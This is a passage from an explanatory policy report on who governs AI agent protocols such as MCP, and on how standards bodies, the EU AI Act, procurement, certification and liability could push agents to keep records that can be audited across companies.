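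Similar foundations share power more widely. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes, reserves up to ten board seats for people other than platinum members' representatives, including two elected by its projects' developers. It also has an advisory body for companies that use the software but don't sell it. A similar body for agent protocols could give banks and hospitals a formal way to ask for audit records.

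The Agentic AI Foundation's charter also has a three-year "startup period", which should end in December 2028 if it began at the launch. Until then, any platinum member that contributed a project can veto charter amendments, new policies, additional projects or a higher cap on platinum members. Bucknall and colleagues list Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this power, but not Google, even though A2A joined in August 2026. This may be because Google had already given A2A to the Linux Foundation.

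These vetoes don't apply to MCP's specification. The board handles the budget, publicity and new projects, and the technical committee oversees best practices and the foundation's technical direction. MCP's maintainers could add an audit field without asking either. The vetoes would matter if someone tried to change who runs the foundation, for example by giving consumer groups a board seat.

The board's chair, David Nalley of AWS, presents the foundation as a way to keep a few companies from controlling the technology. In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, Nalley (2026) points to technical committee meetings that anyone can watch and seven working groups that all members can join, including one on observability and traceability and another on governance, risk and regulation. Nalley also credits the foundation's neutrality for a joint OpenAI and Anthropic project that lets tools display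 interactive screens inside a chat. Xiong and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, also value having a neutral body early on to manage versions, tests and changes.

These are useful ways to take part, but the working groups can only make proposals. A group that agreed on a format for traces would still need MCP's maintainers to adopt it.

### How the IETF chooses its leaders

The IETF has no formal members. Anyone can join a working group, and the group's chairs decide when it has reached rough consensus, often after asking people to hum for or against an idea. A nominating committee chooses most of the organisation's leaders, usually for two-year terms. The committee's ten voting members are picked at random from volunteers who meet conditions such as having attended three of the last five meetings.

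The IETF community can also remove a leader if 20 eligible participants sign a petition and a recall committee, chosen by the same kind of random draw, approves the removal by a three-quarters vote. MCP and the Agentic AI Foundation have no comparable process.

Large companies are still influential at the IETF. They can pay employees to work on standards full-time, although the employees formally take part as individuals. Bucknall and colleagues cite an analysis in which the most influential 10 percent of contributors wrote 32 to 42 percent of draft standards from 2010 to 2019. Other critics think a confrontational style of debate discourages nonprofit groups.

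The result of a random draw also depends on who is eligible. If 40 percent of eligible volunteers worked for a handful of large technology companies, those companies' employees would get at least six of the ten seats in about 17 percent of draws. With a 60 percent share, they would do so in about 63 percent of draws. The IETF limits how many committee members can come from any one employer, but several large companies could still hold a majority between them.

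An open process doesn't guarantee good oversight. Few banks were following the open work on TLS 1.3 when the IETF removed the feature they used for monitoring. The IETF's rules make its leaders answerable to participants, but most people who would benefit from agents' audit records will never attend a standards meeting.

### Whether a small group would block audit or speed it up

MCP's governance structure makes it easier for one person to block a safeguard than to introduce one. If all six core maintainers voted to make servers refuse any call without a trace identifier, a single lead maintainer could stop the change. But if a lead maintainer wanted the same rule, the core maintainers would have to agree to it or the leads would have to replace them.

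Anthropic, which employs the leads, might have a reason to want a proposal for complete records blocked, because it sells agents and the records would sometimes show that its own agents made a costly mistake. Bucknall and colleagues warn that lead maintainers could favour their company's models, obstruct features that help competitors, or refuse security measures that don't suit their employer. They do not allege that anyone has done this.

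There is little evidence so far that vendors have blocked oversight measures. Anthropic declined OX Security's proposed change to how local servers start, but that change would have broken every existing local server. The maintainers also left trace fields optional, which fits their general preference for writing down what developers already do. Vendors who disliked audits might have made the same choices, but so might cautious maintainers.

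There is better evidence that a small group can act quickly. The July 2026 revision made gateway-readable headers compulsory only 20 months after MCP's launch, while a larger body that needed broad consensus might have taken years. But the maintainers' employers had good reason to want the revision, since it made MCP easier for large services to run. The revision shows that concentrated control can help oversight when overseers and vendors want the same thing, but an audit requirement that exposes vendors to lawsuits would be a much harder test.

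Bucknall and colleagues accept that central control might be good, or even necessary, for security. Defenders can add that a fast-growing project needs a few people to keep its design coherent, and that it can share power later. But Bucknall and colleagues found no end date for any part of the arrangement except the foundation's startup period.

People who dislike how MCP is run could also copy it and start a rival project, known as a fork, which MCP's licence permits. But lock-in makes this difficult, so it protects the people who control a standard as well as the standard itself. A fork would begin with no servers or clients of its own, and most of the companies that could afford to back it already support MCP through the foundation. It could work with MCP's existing servers and clients by staying fully compatible, but then it couldn't require anything that MCP's users didn't already do.

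Outsiders should at least be able to notice if a lead blocks an audit requirement. The maintainers must record their decisions and discussions on the project's chat server, and the leads are expected to explain their reasoning in public. The project can keep some conversations private, so the public explanation might still be incomplete.

### Voluntary standards from NIST and other bodies

In February 2026, NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes three kinds of work: voluntary guidelines to support industry-led standards, help for open protocols, and research on agents' identity and security. The National Science Foundation is also funding work on the security of open-source software, including agent protocols. The initiative can therefore give MCP's maintainers advice and possibly money, but it can't order them to add a safeguard.

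The initiative has produced mostly preparatory work so far. It began with a request for information about agent security, a round of listening sessions and the concept paper on identity by Booth and colleagues. The agency followed up with blog posts on identity, including Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

NIST has also published related work outside the initiative, often using "super intelligence" (SI) for what it used to call AI. NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI agents and ways to limit them, with comments due by 18 December. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a meeting of more than 400 people and lists monitoring and evidence collection among the topics for further work.

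The most practical document for overseers is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency). Its ten practices include watching for unexpected activity, checking that the monitors work, keeping evidence and shutting down unwanted activity. These cover much of what oversight capacity requires, but they are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents. They also cover only activity within one organisation, so they would not help much in a dispute among firms A, B and C.

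In October 2026 NIST joined the Agentic AI Foundation as an associate member. It can take part in the foundation's work and propose new working groups, but it cannot vote.

The IETF may affect the protocols more directly. Agent identity came up repeatedly at its latest meeting, in San Francisco, according to *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026). The group that maintains OAuth discussed it, as did one that works on identity for software running across several systems. The IETF also held a session called AUDIT, on delegation and traceability, in a format it uses to explore whether a topic needs its own working group.

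IETF standards are voluntary too, but MCP already depends on several of them. Its permission check uses OAuth, so if the IETF agreed on a way to record delegation in OAuth, MCP's maintainers could adopt it without designing their own. MCP also takes the format of its trace fields from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) finds less direct duplication between the two bodies' AI work than one might expect.

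Bucknall and colleagues report that two other bodies have begun writing standards specifically for agents: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry. ITU standards become compulsory only when a country adopts them in its own law. Chinese standards can be compulsory or recommended, so the institute's work could become either.

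A separate Chinese standard could lead to two incompatible formats for agents' records, and adapters between them might lose information. A split is not inevitable, since the large Chinese companies Huawei and Ant Group are gold members of the Agentic AI Foundation and have a commercial reason to want their agents to work with everyone else's.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is binding. It divides AI systems by risk and sets extensive requirements for high-risk ones, including documentation and monitoring (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*). High-risk uses include hiring and deciding who gets credit, but not booking a trip to Munich, so these rules would not help the investigator of that booking.

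The Act would cover a bank that uses an agent to assess loan applications. The company that supplies the system, which the Act calls the provider, must design it to record events automatically and to let people understand what it is doing, override it and stop it. The bank, as the deployer, must assign competent people to oversee it. Both must keep the system's logs for at least six months.

This last duty covers only logs under each company's control. If the bank's agent delegates an income check to another firm's agent, the other firm may hold the most important records. The Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to agree in writing with their suppliers on the information and technical access the providers need. But it exempts suppliers who publish their tools under free and open-source licences, as many developers of MCP servers do.

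The Act places these duties on the companies that supply and use AI systems and doesn't require MCP's maintainers to change anything. A provider could keep every record the Act requires in a format that no other company can read. The Act may therefore produce more records without making them easier to connect.

The EU AI Act's original text applied most duties for high-risk AI from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Which date applies to a company depends on the Act's current text.

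One reason for the proposed delay was that the harmonised standards were late. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU officially lists a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the legal duties the standard covers. The Commission originally wanted the AI Act standards by April 2025, but they were still unfinished when it proposed the delay.

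Harmonised standards may be the EU's best way to influence agent protocols. If a logging standard required records that can be matched across companies, providers would want MCP and A2A to carry the identifiers needed for matching. The protocols' maintainers would then get requests for this from their own users as well as from regulators.

| Measure | Does it bind anyone? | Who acts on it | Does it reach the protocol? |
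|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's initiative | No | Companies and maintainers who choose to | Only through advice and funding |
| US incident practices | No | Mainly organisations that train or test agents | No |
| IETF standards | No | Developers who adopt them | Yes, if the maintainers build on them |
| ITU standards | Only if a country makes them law | Depends on the country | Possibly |
| Chinese standards | Only if the government makes them compulsory | Companies operating in China | Possibly |
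| EU AI Act | Yes | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | No |
| EU harmonised standards | No, but following them makes compliance easier to show | Mainly providers | Indirectly, through what providers ask for |

### Procurement, certification, defaults and liability

Bucknall and colleagues advise policymakers to accept that important standards can come from outside the official bodies, because slower formal processes may lose to industry projects. A government that designed its own agent protocol could easily repeat the failure of OSI. It has better options, some of which don't need the consent of MCP's maintainers.

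Governments can impose requirements through procurement, which Faveri and colleagues call the "power of the purse". A ministry could hire only travel agents that pass on trace identifiers and keep records for a year. It could also make each supplier demand the same from its subcontractors, so that the duty still applies when B passes a task to C. But B could offer the ministry a service that meets these terms and keep its old one for everybody else. The federal HTTPS mandate had a similarly narrow reach. Procurement should work better in markets where public bodies are the main customers, such as defence.

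Certification can cover things that other programs cannot access. For example, an inspector could visit B, pick 50 bookings at random and ask for the records behind each one. But MCP servers can change without notice, so a certificate should expire and should name the exact software version and tool definitions that the inspector examined. An inspector whom B selects and pays may also be reluctant to fail B. Bucknall and colleagues suggest free, automatic scanning of MCP servers, which would avoid that conflict of interest but could not examine B's private records.

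Defaults in popular products are probably the fastest option. If ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini warned users about servers that drop trace identifiers, thousands of developers would have a reason to fix them within weeks. A government wouldn't have to pass a law, but it would have to persuade companies that may not want the records themselves. Defaults would also do little for B's internal records, because another company's product can't check those.

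Liability works differently because it makes missing records expensive. In the earlier worked example, an operator's records cost it 3 and are worth 5 to outsiders, so operators would vote to keep the old version of the protocol. Suppose courts make each operator without records pay 5 on average. The old version is then worth 5 − 8s to an operator, where s is the share of operators on the audited version, and the audited version is still worth 1 + 8s. The tipping point falls from 56.25 percent to 25 percent. Operators would also now vote for the audited version, because each gets 9 if everyone uses it, compared with 5 if everyone stays on the old one.

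Liability alone would not start the change, however, because the first operator to move would still earn 1 instead of 5. A government could combine liability with procurement. If its suppliers and their partners made up a little over a quarter of the market, the rest would follow.

Liability also has a circular problem, because people often need records to prove that a company is liable. If B keeps none, A may be unable to show that B's agent changed March to April. The law can solve this by counting missing evidence against the company that should have it. Under a new EU directive on product liability, which covers software, courts presume that a company's product was defective if the company fails to disclose evidence it was ordered to produce. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026.

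Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury or damaged property. Firm A could not use it to recover €2,900. But A could put a similar rule in its contract with B, requiring B to refund any disputed booking for which it can't produce the records.
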